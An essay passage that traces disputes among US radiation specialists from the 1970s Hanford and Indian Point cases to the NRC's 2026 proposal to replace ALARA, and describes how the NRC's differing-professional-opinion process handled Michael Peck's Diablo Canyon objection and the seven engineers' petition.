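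Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), mostly accepted the official explanation. According to GAO's *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979), officials had seriously considered replacing Mancuso years before anyone knew of the 1974 findings. The AEC never produced comparable early evidence against Tamplin. The auditors criticised the officials for waiting so long, and the delay hurt them because by 1977 a decision based on his slow work looked like punishment. GAO also saw an "image problem" in the choice of successors, since the government was using the same contractors to develop nuclear power and to study its safety.

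Mancuso published his results in 1977 with Alice Stewart, who had linked X-rays in pregnancy to childhood cancer, and the statistician George Kneale. They concluded that radiation was raising the workers' cancer risk far more than official estimates predicted. If they were right, the harm was visible in people whose employer had deliberately kept their doses low, and nobody needed to extrapolate from Hiroshima anymore.

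Many reviewers thought the statistics could not support this. In *Critique of MSK Report*, a review for the NRC, Kleitman objected that the three had grouped the data arbitrarily and given no confidence intervals for their doubling doses. He approved of the change of contractor but wanted the data analysed further. Cohen (1981), in *Limitations and Problems in Deriving Risk Estimates for Low-level Radiation Exposure*, examined further problems. One was the "healthy worker effect", which can hide harm because people with jobs are healthier than the general population. Another was the habit of picking results from a long list, since anyone who tests enough kinds of cancer will find one that rises with dose by chance.

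At Pacific Northwest Laboratory, Ethel Gilbert studied the same workforce with Department of Energy money, so she had the same image problem. *The Hanford Study* (Gilbert, 1984) tested 17 types of cancer and found a significant link with dose only for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, and that link was based on three deaths.

Gilbert also found a serious error in a revised analysis that Kneale's team published in 1981. To estimate how dangerous each worker's job was, the team sorted workers by how closely Hanford monitored them for radioactivity inside the body. It placed each worker in his final category from his first day, although workers could take years to reach it. Those who died early never had time to reach the category that matched their work, and she showed that this biased the result towards a link between radiation and death.

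Her own results did not show that low doses were safe. For most cancers combined, her 95 percent confidence interval ran from below zero to a 3 percent increase per rem, and that upper limit was ten times the BEIR III estimate. The interval included both no effect and the 1 percent per rem that Gofman and Tamplin had assumed in 1969, and there were too few deaths to decide between them. Stewart, Kneale and Mancuso (1980) pointed out in *The Hanford Data* that Britain's official radiation protection board called their conclusions invalid but had itself linked two of the three cancers they identified to radiation, using essentially the same records.

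### Karl Morgan's change of view

Karl Morgan helped set the radiation limits he later attacked. He directed health physics at Oak Ridge until 1972 and was the first president of the Health Physics Society. For twenty years he chaired the committee that set standards for tritium and other radioactive substances. By 1978 he was arguing that people were developing cancer at doses below the permissible level and that the Japanese data understated the risk. He made this case in *Cancer and low level ionizing radiation*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and his evidence included the Hanford deaths.

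Accounts conflict on why Karl Morgan left Oak Ridge. The Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Karl Z. Morgan* says he retired in 1972. *Karl Morgan*, published by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, says he resigned because his superiors ordered him to suppress information about the toxicity of plutonium. In the Department of Energy interview *Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D*, Morgan said he left as a federal retiree, and complained that the laboratory had not offered him the paid work it gave some others, because he was "never a yes-man". He was in his mid-sixties, an ordinary age to retire, though he may also have left angry.

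Morgan moved to the Georgia Institute of Technology and later testified in more than 150 cases for people who said radiation had injured them. After the Three Mile Island accident, he sent the NRC suggestions for disposing of contaminated water without releasing the tritium into the air. The agency's judges threw out his testimony. Lauriston Taylor, who had chaired the NCRP for many years and had once been Morgan's close friend, was advising the other side. Morgan eventually called the NRC dishonest. He also told his interviewers that he could name four women "that have been killed" after opposing nuclear power, an accusation far outside his expertise.

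### The resignations of 1976

Robert Pollard coordinated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) licensing review of the third reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City. He handed his supervisor his resignation on 13 January 1976. Minutes later, Mike Wallace of CBS told the NRC's chairman, William Anders, about it during a filmed interview. The agency's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976) announced two inquiries, one into Pollard's technical points and one into how the agency heard its employees' views. The NRC later created a formal procedure for staff dissent.

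Before going public, Pollard raised his concerns with colleagues. NRC rules specified four valve arrangements for sealing pipes that pass through a reactor's containment building, and allowed others only if somebody could show that they were acceptable on "some other defined basis". Pollard (1976) found in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* that many pipes at Indian Point 3 matched none of the four. When he asked the NRC's containment specialists about this, they said they knew, other licensed plants were no different, and it was too late to change the design. The official safety evaluation said the design met the "intent" of the rules.

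Pollard's complaint was therefore partly a report of a violation and partly a threshold dispute, because the exception left the staff to judge what was acceptable. A task group re-examined his points, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told a congressman in March that they were "not new" and had been adequately considered. This was a poor answer to Pollard, who knew the staff had considered the valves but disagreed with their decision.

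Three managers in General Electric's nuclear division at San Jose, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned about three weeks after Pollard. They called in the press and said they would work full time for a June referendum to curb new reactors in California. In his resignation letter, which a student newspaper reprinted as *Gregory Minor* (1976), Minor called reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet."

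Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that the men claimed they had told their superiors about their doubts, while the company said they had never mentioned "any broad concern". Both could be true, because an engineer can report many faults without telling his manager that he has lost faith in the product. Some of their reasons for leaving were technical, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Others, such as India's atomic test and American plans to sell reactors abroad, were outside the control of any manager in San Jose, so no internal procedure could have satisfied the men. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, which sought to teach reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. Voters rejected the referendum.

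### Audiences for stronger claims

The Joint Committee, which had defended the AEC's limits in 1969, called all four engineers as witnesses in 1976. Its *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976) ran to 1,797 pages. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader praised the engineers as heroic before they had testified and referred readers to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which Pollard joined.

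Pollard used stronger language for this wider audience. His written report was blunt in places, but on the valves it asked the NRC to re-evaluate the design and, if it was acceptable, to publish the technical basis for that conclusion. In public he called Indian Point "an accident waiting to happen", according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. The chairman of the utility, Consolidated Edison, replied that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. Neither remark would have helped an engineer decide what to do about the valves. The twelve-year record is also weak evidence of safety, because a plant with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each year would still have almost a nine in ten chance of avoiding one for twelve years.

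Campaign groups could also pass on anonymous complaints. In January 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists forwarded a document on fuel-handling accidents to an NRC commissioner for someone who did not want to be named.

Courts rewarded certainty more directly. A plaintiff usually has to show that radiation more probably than not caused a particular cancer. *Johnston v. United States* (Kelly, 1984), a federal judge's ruling, gives an example in which 100 people receive a large dose and about 25 die of cancer, five more than expected. The chance that radiation caused any one of those cancers is only one in five, so an expert who accepts these figures cannot help the plaintiff. If 100 rem doubles the risk of cancer, a worker would need more than twenty years at the full limit of 5 rem a year before radiation became the more probable cause. Lawyers for injured workers therefore needed experts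 who believed that the risks or the doses were higher.

In a case concerning four people with cancer who had worked around radium-painted aircraft dials in Wichita, Morgan used a "superlinear" curve, on which each rem does more harm at low doses than at high ones. He estimated that the average dose in the plant was 14 millirem an hour for about fifteen years, or 28 rem per 2,000-hour working year. Gofman thought a similar figure "very reasonable".

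Kelly was sceptical of the government's case when the trial began, but by the end he was convinced that ordinary ventilation would have cleared most of the radon gas on which Morgan had based his estimate, and that body scans proved the workers had no radium inside them. The plaintiffs lost, and Kelly called Gofman an "alarmist" who enjoyed the "limelight". The nuclear side used the ruling. *Politics of information*, a critics' account from about 1985, complains that a former AEC official gave a newspaper reporter an underlined copy.

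Lawsuits also paid for research. Morgan was the plaintiffs' only witness in a class action over Three Mile Island that created a fund for studies of low-dose radiation, which produced more than $15 million with interest. He then chaired the fund, which gave Stewart about $2 million so she could continue studying nuclear workers without government money.

Supporters sometimes dropped the conditions attached to an estimate. *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a 2007 tribute in The Nation, asks whether reactor emissions could kill up to 32,000 Americans a year. As support, it cites an estimate of 14,000 deaths that assumes every American receives the maximum permitted dose. Gofman had stated this assumption in his first paper, but the figure was more useful to campaigners without it.

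### The specialists who stayed

Most specialists did not leave, and many thought those who did were wrong. Taylor (1980) blamed the whole controversy on congressional committees "more interested in headlines than facts", a willing press and a few publicity-seeking "scientists". He thought that without them, experts would have discussed low doses in their ordinary meetings, at a pace that suited the question's modest importance. *Is There a Large Risk of Radiation?* (Shihab-Eldin, Shlyakhter and Wilson, 1992) reviewed reported cancer excesses in the United States and Britain and usually found a more likely explanation than radiation.

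Taylor had a point about the science, since the critics' largest estimates held up poorly under review. But the AEC had set aside its own staff's tighter limits until public pressure grew, so he was too confident about the ordinary meetings.

Some specialists who stayed also disagreed with the AEC. When Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists began to challenge the agency on reactor safety, he did not know that anyone inside shared his group's views. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* quotes him expressing surprise at how many people at Oak Ridge and the National Reactor Testing Station held views close to his own.

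Nobody knows how many dissenting specialists left and became public opponents, or how many raised an objection and got what they wanted. The known cases are skewed toward public resignations, which leave records such as hearings, lawsuits and obituaries. When a specialist persuades a supervisor to change a drawing, the changed drawing may be the only record. Forrest Western and Lester Rogers, who drafted the shelved limits and eventually saw the AEC propose similar ones, are known mainly because Walker had access to the agency's files. Even if 95 of every 100 disputes had ended as theirs did and five as Tamplin's did, the public record would still consist mostly of those five.

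## How far radiation specialists remain divided, and the 2026 dispute over US rules

Surveys can reach specialists who never complained in public, as well as the angriest ones, who resigned or sued. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), the political scientists Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported survey answers from 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. This lack of consent was eventually Gofman's reason for opposing nuclear power altogether.

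Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government rated nuclear risks higher than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. A single survey is not enough to establish why. Working for a federal laboratory may make people less worried about radiation, or worried people may avoid such jobs and leave them, as Gofman did. If many do leave, the remaining staff will agree with each other more than the profession as a whole does, and an agency that consults only its own experts will underestimate the disagreement.

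The survey is more than thirty years old and covered scientists in general, so it cannot measure how many radiation specialists accept the linear no-threshold model (LNT) today. It does show that the split of the 1970s involved more than a few difficult personalities.

In the same year, the psychologist Paul Slovic described an experiment in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*. He asked 103 college students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in its management. The students gave bad news the top rating far more often than good news. The only good news that had much effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had been given legal power to shut the plant down.

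Slovic thought bad news affects trust more than good news does, partly because an accident or a lie is a definite event, while years of safe operation are not. He also thought distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds. The students' ratings support the claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain. But the students were reacting to imaginary events in one sitting, so their ratings cannot show that distrust lasts for decades, or that a radiation biologist would react the same way.

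### The current evidence on low doses

Gilbert's Hanford study had too few deaths to distinguish no risk from a risk of 1 percent per rem. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) later pooled the records of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States for the INWORKS study. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 0.5 percent per rem, with a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 percent. When the researchers looked only at cumulative doses below about 10 rem, the estimate roughly doubled and the interval widened.

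The doubled figure is close to the 1 percent per rem that Gofman and Tamplin assumed in 1969. It weakens the AEC's argument that slow exposure does much less harm, because these workers received their doses over years. It does not vindicate Gofman and Tamplin's calculation, which applied one percentage to every cancer.

Critics of LNT object that such studies cannot fully account for smoking, diet and medical X-rays, any of which could outweigh a small effect. INWORKS had no smoking histories, but leaving out cancers of the lung and its lining changed the result only modestly, which suggests that neither smoking nor asbestos explains most of the result.

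The critics also have evidence from people exposed to high natural radiation. Nair and colleagues (2009) followed about 70,000 residents of part of coastal Kerala, India, where the sand contains radioactive thorium, and found no rise in cancer with dose. Their 95 percent interval for the change in cancer risk ran from a fall of about 0.6 percent per rem to a rise of about 0.5 percent. The upper end overlaps with the INWORKS interval, so both studies are compatible with a small risk, but only the Kerala study is also compatible with none.

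Some critics go further and argue for *hormesis*, the idea that low doses are beneficial. In 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received three petitions asking it to abandon LNT, partly on this ground. The petitioners wanted to double the workers' limit to 10 rem a year, raise the public's limit to match, and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis and no support for it among authoritative scientific bodies.

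A threshold would be a smaller departure from LNT. According to a 2020 review that the NRC cites, any threshold is no higher than 1 rem. The average American receives about 0.62 rem a year from natural and man-made sources, roughly half of it from medicine, and so passes 1 rem in under two years. If the threshold applies to a lifetime's total, almost everyone exceeds it. It could matter if it applies to the rate of exposure, as the critics' argument about cell repair implies, but no study has established such a rate.

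### The 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It also directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA, the duty to reduce doses below the legal limit where that is reasonable. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, quotes the order's claim that the two "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". The order's example was that plants had to protect people against radiation below natural levels.

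This example is less absurd than it sounds, because under the linear model an extra millirem adds the same risk whether or not a person already receives 300 from natural sources. Regulators can limit only the extra one. The comparison with natural radiation still helps in deciding how much money to spend on preventing it.

The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, acted before the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory, once the National Reactor Testing Station, had argued for dropping ALARA in a report issued in about the summer of 2025. The report also recommended higher dose limits for workers and the public, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department eliminated ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, citing "economic and operational burdens". Zhang dates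 the change to 2025 and says the department made it without a public rulemaking.

### What the NRC proposed

The NRC released its own proposal on 1 July 2026, and its scientific conclusions gave the order little support. The NRC called the linear model the most appropriate one available and found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". The order had directed the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, under which a dose below the limit would need no further attention. The NRC decided that the evidence did not justify relying on such limits for cancer, because nobody had established a dose below which cancer does not occur.

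The NRC nevertheless proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations and guidance and replace it with a "graded approach to dose management". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes this approach as relying largely on existing precautions, such as training, monitoring and warning signs. In the NRC's examples for workers, an expected dose above 0.1 rem a year would require training and one above 0.5 rem would require individual monitoring, as they do now. Operators would no longer have a general duty to keep reducing doses between those thresholds.

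An operator could decide whether a further protective measure is worthwhile by comparing its cost with $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids. For members of the public, the planned guidance would not require any analysis when the projected dose is below 25 millirem a year. The public limit would stay at 100 millirem a year, which the NRC adopted in 1991 to replace the previous limit of 500. Today's limit for any one person is already below the 170 millirem average that Gofman and Tamplin attacked.

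The agency mainly complains that people applying ALARA have stopped asking whether a dose reduction is reasonable. It says that many plants spend far more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem, and that expectations may vary between inspectors. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had made a similar complaint. The society thinks ALARA should balance costs against benefits, but Zhang quotes its view that ALARA "often results in a practice of dose minimization".

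The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). He expected little change at existing large reactors but thought companies designing smaller ones could move faster if they knew what the agency wanted. In an undated essay, *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, he objected to an "open-ended expectation that exposure should always be reduced further".

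A fixed price per person-rem does answer that objection, and the NRC has used one before. Its 1975 rule for reactors set the price at $1,000, or about $4,400 in 2014 dollars, the same dollars as the $5,200 figure. The agency calls its new approach "objective", but it got the $5,200 by multiplying a cancer risk by what people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. That choice is partly moral, as the commissioners admitted in 1975.

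Nieh's assurance in the NRC (2026) press release that the dose limits "remain unchanged" also needs qualifying. The standard limits stay, but the NRC would let operators apply for higher public limits case by case. Workers could exceed the annual limit under a planned extension if they stayed within a multi-year limit.

### The emissions limit

The clearest numerical change concerns radioactive releases. Many licensed facilities must currently keep the dose from their air emissions below 10 millirem a year for the most exposed person nearby. The NRC would let them choose a limit of 25 millirem instead, and would also revise the section of its rules that contains the 1975 design objectives for reactors. The agency calculated the added risk by assuming 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem and a lifetime of 70 years. The same calculation gives the risk at the full public limit.

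| Yearly dose | Place in the rules | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 millirem | Present constraint on air emissions | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 25 millirem | Proposed constraint | 8.75 in 10,000 |
| 100 millirem | Public dose limit | 35 in 10,000 |

The agency compares these risks with the 2,000 in 10,000 Americans who would die of cancer anyway and finds them small. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff, compares them with the lifetime risk the EPA aimed for, about 1 in 10,000. The EPA accepted up to about 3 in 10,000, which gave the 10 millirem standard. The network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) states that the EPA considered 25 millirem in 1989 and rejected it as too high.

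This dispute is almost purely about the threshold, since the former officials accept the NRC's dose and risk estimate but still reject the result. More research on cancer would change the numbers in the table, but it could not settle whether a regulator should compare them with the natural cancer rate or with the risks the EPA allows from other pollutants.

It is also unclear who would use the extra allowance. When the EPA set its standard, studies of 412 facilities found that most exposed nobody to more than 1 millirem a year, and none exceeded 10. The Environmental Protection Network objects that the NRC cannot rely on such old data, and asks why a higher limit is needed if the data still hold. The NRC's best answer is that the change would reduce paperwork, because facilities below 25 millirem would keep annual records for inspectors instead of having to send in reports. The former officials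 reply that the agency could simplify reporting without changing the 10 millirem standard.

Their alternative looks better, because releases are the part of the risk calculation that outsiders can check. Under the proposal, a facility could choose to move to the higher figure, and the Environmental Protection Network complains that people living nearby would have no right to be told or to take part in the decision. In Slovic's experiment, the only item that raised trust much was one that gave local people more control over a plant.

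### The missing estimate of harm

According to the same comments, the NRC wants to "have it both ways" by accepting LNT without counting the deaths the model predicts. In its draft regulatory analysis, the agency lists higher exposure of workers and the public under "Benefits". It describes the health effects as "of unknown magnitude" but expects them to be minimal.

A regulator can accept the linear model, in which every millirem carries some risk, and still limit ALARA because some reductions cost too much. But since the NRC accepted the model, it could have used it to estimate the harm, at least for a range of possible exposures.

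The NRC expects the rule to save industry, the states and itself about $10.5 million a year. At the agency's own value of $5,200 per person-rem, roughly 2,000 extra person-rem a year would cancel that saving. That is an extra 0.1 rem a year for each of 20,000 workers, and by the NRC's risk coefficient it corresponds to one expected death. Doses might rise by much less, since the proposal does not require operators to change their practices, but the NRC gives no estimate.

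The saving is also small for a measure meant to revive an industry. The Environmental Protection Network divides the industry's share, $9.53 million, among more than 17,000 licences and gets about $560 per licence. The NRC can answer that its total leaves out benefits it could not quantify, above all faster design of new reactors. But if those benefits are the main reason for the rule, the NRC should be able to name a reactor that ALARA delayed, and the former officials found no such example. They add that if new reactors are as safe as their makers promise, they should meet the present rules more easily.

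One of the weaker objections in the comments is that a newer way of calculating dose loosens the rules. The newer method gives figures about 30 percent lower, so a plant could allow about 42 percent more radiation for the same recorded dose. The arithmetic is correct, but if the newer method is more accurate, as the NRC believes, the old one overstated the dose. The group has a better case against the NRC's plan to delete a rule that limits radiation in public areas to 2 millirem in any hour. The NRC is arguing for more objective standards, and an inspector can check this limit with a meter.

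The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues more strongly against the rule. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said the NRC had correctly reaffirmed that no level of exposure is safe, but would now expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". The NRC's position was more hesitant than he suggested. It found no proof of a threshold, but also said that the margin of error at low doses includes zero. Lyman added that cancer is rising among younger people and that the change "can only increase the risk". The linear model supports his claim about risk, but he offered no evidence that radiation from licensed plants is connected to the rise in cancer.

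### The timetable

The order required final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The agency published the radiation proposal on 15 July and took comments until 31 August. It had not issued a final rule by 1 September, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the planned date.

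Critics had 45 days to judge the radiation proposal while the NRC was also revising more than twenty other rules, including related ones on environmental reviews and radioactive waste. Another of those revisions, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", concerns the committee that had pressed the AEC to reconsider its emission limits after the vote of October 1969.

### What "lasting distrust" can mean

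Some of the present dispute dates from the 1970s, when the Union of Concerned Scientists was already fighting the AEC. The linear model, ALARA and a price per person-rem all became part of the argument over power plants in that decade. Some nuclear supporters have a grievance from the same period, and those who share Calabrese's view of Gofman and Tamplin can see the 2026 proposal as a late correction.

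The old suspicion that the regulator serves the industry also has a new basis. Nieh now describes the NRC's mission as protecting the public and the environment, maintaining security, and enabling "nuclear technology to serve the nation". Readers who remember that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power will probably notice the resemblance, although enabling a technology is not the same as promoting it, and Nieh argues that safety makes nuclear power possible.

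Other causes are recent. Unlike in 1969, a president set the agenda and the deadline, and Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to his doing so as much as to the radiation. The argument over 25 millirem dates from a 1989 EPA decision. The former EPA officials now defending the existing rules say they want the public to have faith in nuclear safety, and they were never dissenters from the nuclear establishment.

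The NRC has not always repeated the AEC's habits either. In 2012 its staff recommended preparing a case for a lower limit on workers' doses, more than twenty years after the international commission had advised an average of 2 rem a year in place of 5. The commissioners refused, much as the AEC's commissioners had refused Western and Rogers, but this time the public could find out what the staff had recommended. The agency also published a notice about the wider revision and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters, most of them unfavourable, before dropping the project in 2016.

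The dispute has also changed direction. In 1969 several AEC divisions resisted lower limits, warning that the public would take a reduction as proof that the old limits were dangerous. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Network warns that looser rules will give opponents "a clear admission" that nuclear power cannot meet the present ones. Both warnings assume that the public will take any change in the rules as an admission that something is wrong. A trusted agency could raise or lower its limits and the public would believe its reasons.

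## How the US nuclear regulator's formal dissent procedure works

Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) when they think the agency has made a bad decision but have no wrongdoing to report. Colleagues then review the objection, and a senior manager must answer it in writing. Tamplin had no such procedure in 1969, when the official who rejected his figures on fallout also controlled his funding.

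In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that dissolved the AEC. Hanson (2025), in *A Sustainable Nuclear Future Requires Transparent Regulation*, quotes Ford's hope that a separate regulator would "maximize regulatory objectivity and impartiality". But Robert Pollard's resignation in 1976 showed that a regulator with no reactors to promote could still lose the confidence of its own engineers. In an early draft of the procedure, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions*, the NRC promised to judge each opinion on its merits and pursue it to a resolution. The NRC later rewrote the rules to follow recommendations from a 2000 audit by its Inspector General and a 2002 report by a panel of managers and a union representative.

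### From conversation to appeal

The NRC expects its staff to settle most disagreements by talking to their supervisors, and nobody has to keep a record of these talks. If talking fails while a document is still a draft, an employee working on or reviewing it can file a *non-concurrence*. The employee writes the objection on a form, the supervisor comments, and the agency adds its evaluation and the outcome. The form stays attached to the draft as it goes up the management chain, so whoever signs the document can read the objection.

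A DPO comes later and contests a position that the NRC has already adopted. Under the NRC's directive on the procedure (NRC, 2023), the position can be technical, legal or a matter of policy, so an employee can use a DPO to argue that the agency accepts too much risk. Allegations of fraud or misconduct go to the Inspector General instead, and employees cannot file a DPO about a matter that the commissioners are still reviewing. Employees may prepare their case during working hours and can keep their names confidential by filing through a manager.

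The 2023 directive set these time goals:

| Step | Who acts | The dissenter's part | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager | Submits the objection and proposes alternatives | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | Programme manager and the manager responsible | Can accept and withdraw, or continue | 10 |
| Choice of panel | The same two and the director of enforcement | Can nominate members | 10 |
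| Review and report | Usually three specialists | Comments on a summary of the issues | 75 |
| Ruling | Head of the office or region responsible | Can ask for a meeting | 30 |
| Appeal | Executive director or the commissioners | Explains the flaws in the ruling | 77 |

The panel should normally include someone from the dissenter's list. No member should have authority over the dissenter, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. Under the directive, the panel should also disregard the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. That rule would have helped Gofman and Tamplin, whose manners and allies took up much of the AEC's attention.

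But the panel only advises, and the ruling normally comes from the head of the office that produced the disputed document, who can reject the panel's report. On appeal, the executive director, the NRC's most senior staff official, can review the case in any way and does not have to appoint a second panel. Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal, so even under these rules Tamplin, who worked for the University of California, would have had to accept the first ruling.

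When the case closes, the dissenter can ask the NRC to publish the file, and the manager who made the ruling decides how much to release. If a published DPO concerns a document on which the NRC is inviting public comment, the notice must mention the DPO. Had the AEC followed such a rule when it sought comments on "as low as practicable" in 1970, it would have had to disclose any formal dissent by Western or Rogers that managers had already agreed to publish.

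### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon earthquakes

Michael Peck was the NRC's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, for five years. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had calculated how earthquakes with peak ground accelerations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.75 g would affect it (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). The strongest was a hypothetical earthquake on the nearby Hosgri fault. In January 2011 PG&E reported that three other local faults could produce between 0.60 and 0.68 g, up to 70 percent more than the 0.4 g earthquake but less than the Hosgri one.

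PG&E concluded that the Hosgri calculation covered the new faults. Peck objected that this calculation used more lenient assumptions. For instance, it assumed that vital pipes would absorb more of the vibration, and it left out the extra load from a ruptured coolant pipe. The calculated stress on some equipment was therefore higher in the stricter 0.4 g calculation than in the 0.75 g Hosgri one. *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* (Peck, 2015) gives the example of the control rod mechanisms on top of the reactor, where the stress was about twice as high. Equipment that passed the Hosgri test could still fail the stricter test once PG&E added the new faults to the stricter test.

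Peck recommended enforcement action in February 2011. By his later account, the NRC concluded that August that PG&E had to check the new data against all three earthquakes. PG&E then asked to make the Hosgri calculation the plant's official standard, but Peck says the NRC had it withdraw the request because the method departed from the agency's acceptance criteria. When a draft inspection report still accepted PG&E's assessment, Peck filed a non-concurrence. Macfarlane (2014), the NRC's chairman, later sent a copy to a congresswoman who had asked for it at a hearing. Peck thought the agency's reply to the non-concurrence explained why the licence requirement made little sense but didn't show that the plant met it.

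Peck filed a DPO on 19 July 2013. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, a set of emails and schedules about the case, shows how the agency chose the panel. Peck had to ask whether anyone from his list would be on it. He warned that one proposed member worked in the same division as the specialist mainly responsible for the agency's position. By his account, the specialist had earlier reported him to the Inspector General, who cleared him. The NRC then proposed someone else from the same division. Peck pointed out that the conflict was the same, but accepted the panel on the understanding that the specialist would have no part in the review.

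At the time, the agency aimed to rule within 120 calendar days. It took 302, after extending the deadline four times for reasons that included staff leave, a government shutdown and a wait for information from PG&E. Peck lost, and appealed in June 2014. Mark Satorius, the executive director, rejected the appeal 77 days later.

New Times, a local newspaper, quotes the panel's finding that ground motions from one of the new faults "do not exceed the levels evaluated" when the plant was designed and licensed. Satorius wrote that Peck had defined the licensing basis too narrowly by leaving out the Hosgri evaluation. He also relied on a July meeting at which, he said, he and Peck had agreed that there was no immediate safety problem.

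Peck did not dispute this, but thought it missed the point. His *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014) compared the case to Fukushima, the Japanese plant where a tsunami caused meltdowns in 2011. A seismologist had warned in 2004 that the plant's sea wall was too low. That did not seem an immediate safety problem either, because people thought a large tsunami was unlikely.

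Like Pollard's case at Indian Point, Peck's was partly an allegation of a licence violation, this time by PG&E. If Peck described the events of 2011 correctly, he had a good argument about the licence, since the NRC had twice declined to let the Hosgri calculation replace the stricter test. The plant could still have been safe, because an analysis of stronger shaking is some evidence that it would survive weaker shaking. Satorius left the plant running but conceded that Peck had raised "important concerns with our processes" (Blood, 2014, *Regulators reject call for nuke plant shutdown*), and promised to evaluate how the agency reviews new earthquake data.

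The panel's report had been ready since April 2014. The Associated Press disclosed Peck's dissent in August, and the NRC published the file on 10 September. The same day, PG&E released research showing that one of the disputed faults was twice as long as scientists had believed. The campaign group Friends of the Earth went to court over the plant's licence, citing the panel's report as the first public evidence of a change it considered unlawful. It also petitioned the NRC, which issued its final decision in April 2017.

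Peck lost his case and went outside the agency to a senator, but he still had a place in the profession. He was working for the NRC as a reactor instructor in Tennessee when it rejected his appeal. In June 2016 the California Public Utilities Commission's draft *Resolution E-4785* (2016) listed him as a candidate for the state committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon.

### The seven engineers' petition

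In February 2016, seven electrical engineers at the NRC petitioned the agency to take enforcement action, using a rule that lets anyone do so. Fairewinds, a group critical of nuclear power, reports in *2.206 "Put Up or Shut Down" Petition* that they signed as private citizens.

In January 2012, one of the three conductors that bring outside power to the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois broke loose. The reactor shut down automatically, but the protection system for the circuits that fed vital cooling equipment did not detect the fault, and a worker had to open the breakers by hand. The unbalanced voltage from such a fault can burn out the motors that drive emergency cooling. Gardner (2016), in *U.S. NRC engineers urge fix for nuclear power stations*, reported that NRC engineers were concerned that nearly every American plant had the same flaw. They wanted the NRC to order plants to correct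 it or shut down, and asked for a response by 21 March.

The NRC had warned plant operators about the flaw in a bulletin in July 2012, so both sides agreed that it existed. They disagreed about how long plants could run before fixing it. On 21 March, the agency accepted the petition for review but declined to act immediately, according to The News Courier's *NRC accepts open phase petition, declines immediate action request* (2016). The NRC wrote to the engineers that its staff did not want to take enforcement action that would force shutdowns while plants dealt with the problem.

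A petition suited the engineers' purpose better than a DPO. They wanted an order to the plants, whereas a DPO is a request for the NRC to reconsider its own position. A petition is public from the start, while the agency keeps DPO records internal until the case closes. The engineers also wanted an answer in about a month, and Peck had waited ten months for the first ruling on his DPO. They may simply have run out of patience. *Dangerous Flaw Threatens to Close Nation's Nuclear Fleet*, a contributor's post on HuffPost, describes four years of "increasingly tense internal discussion" before the petition.

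David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists asked why the public should trust the NRC if its own employees had to petition it. That is a fair question about the agency's speed. But seven employees signed a public petition that could have closed most of the country's reactors, which suggests they did not expect to lose their jobs for it.

### Use, results and fear of reprisal

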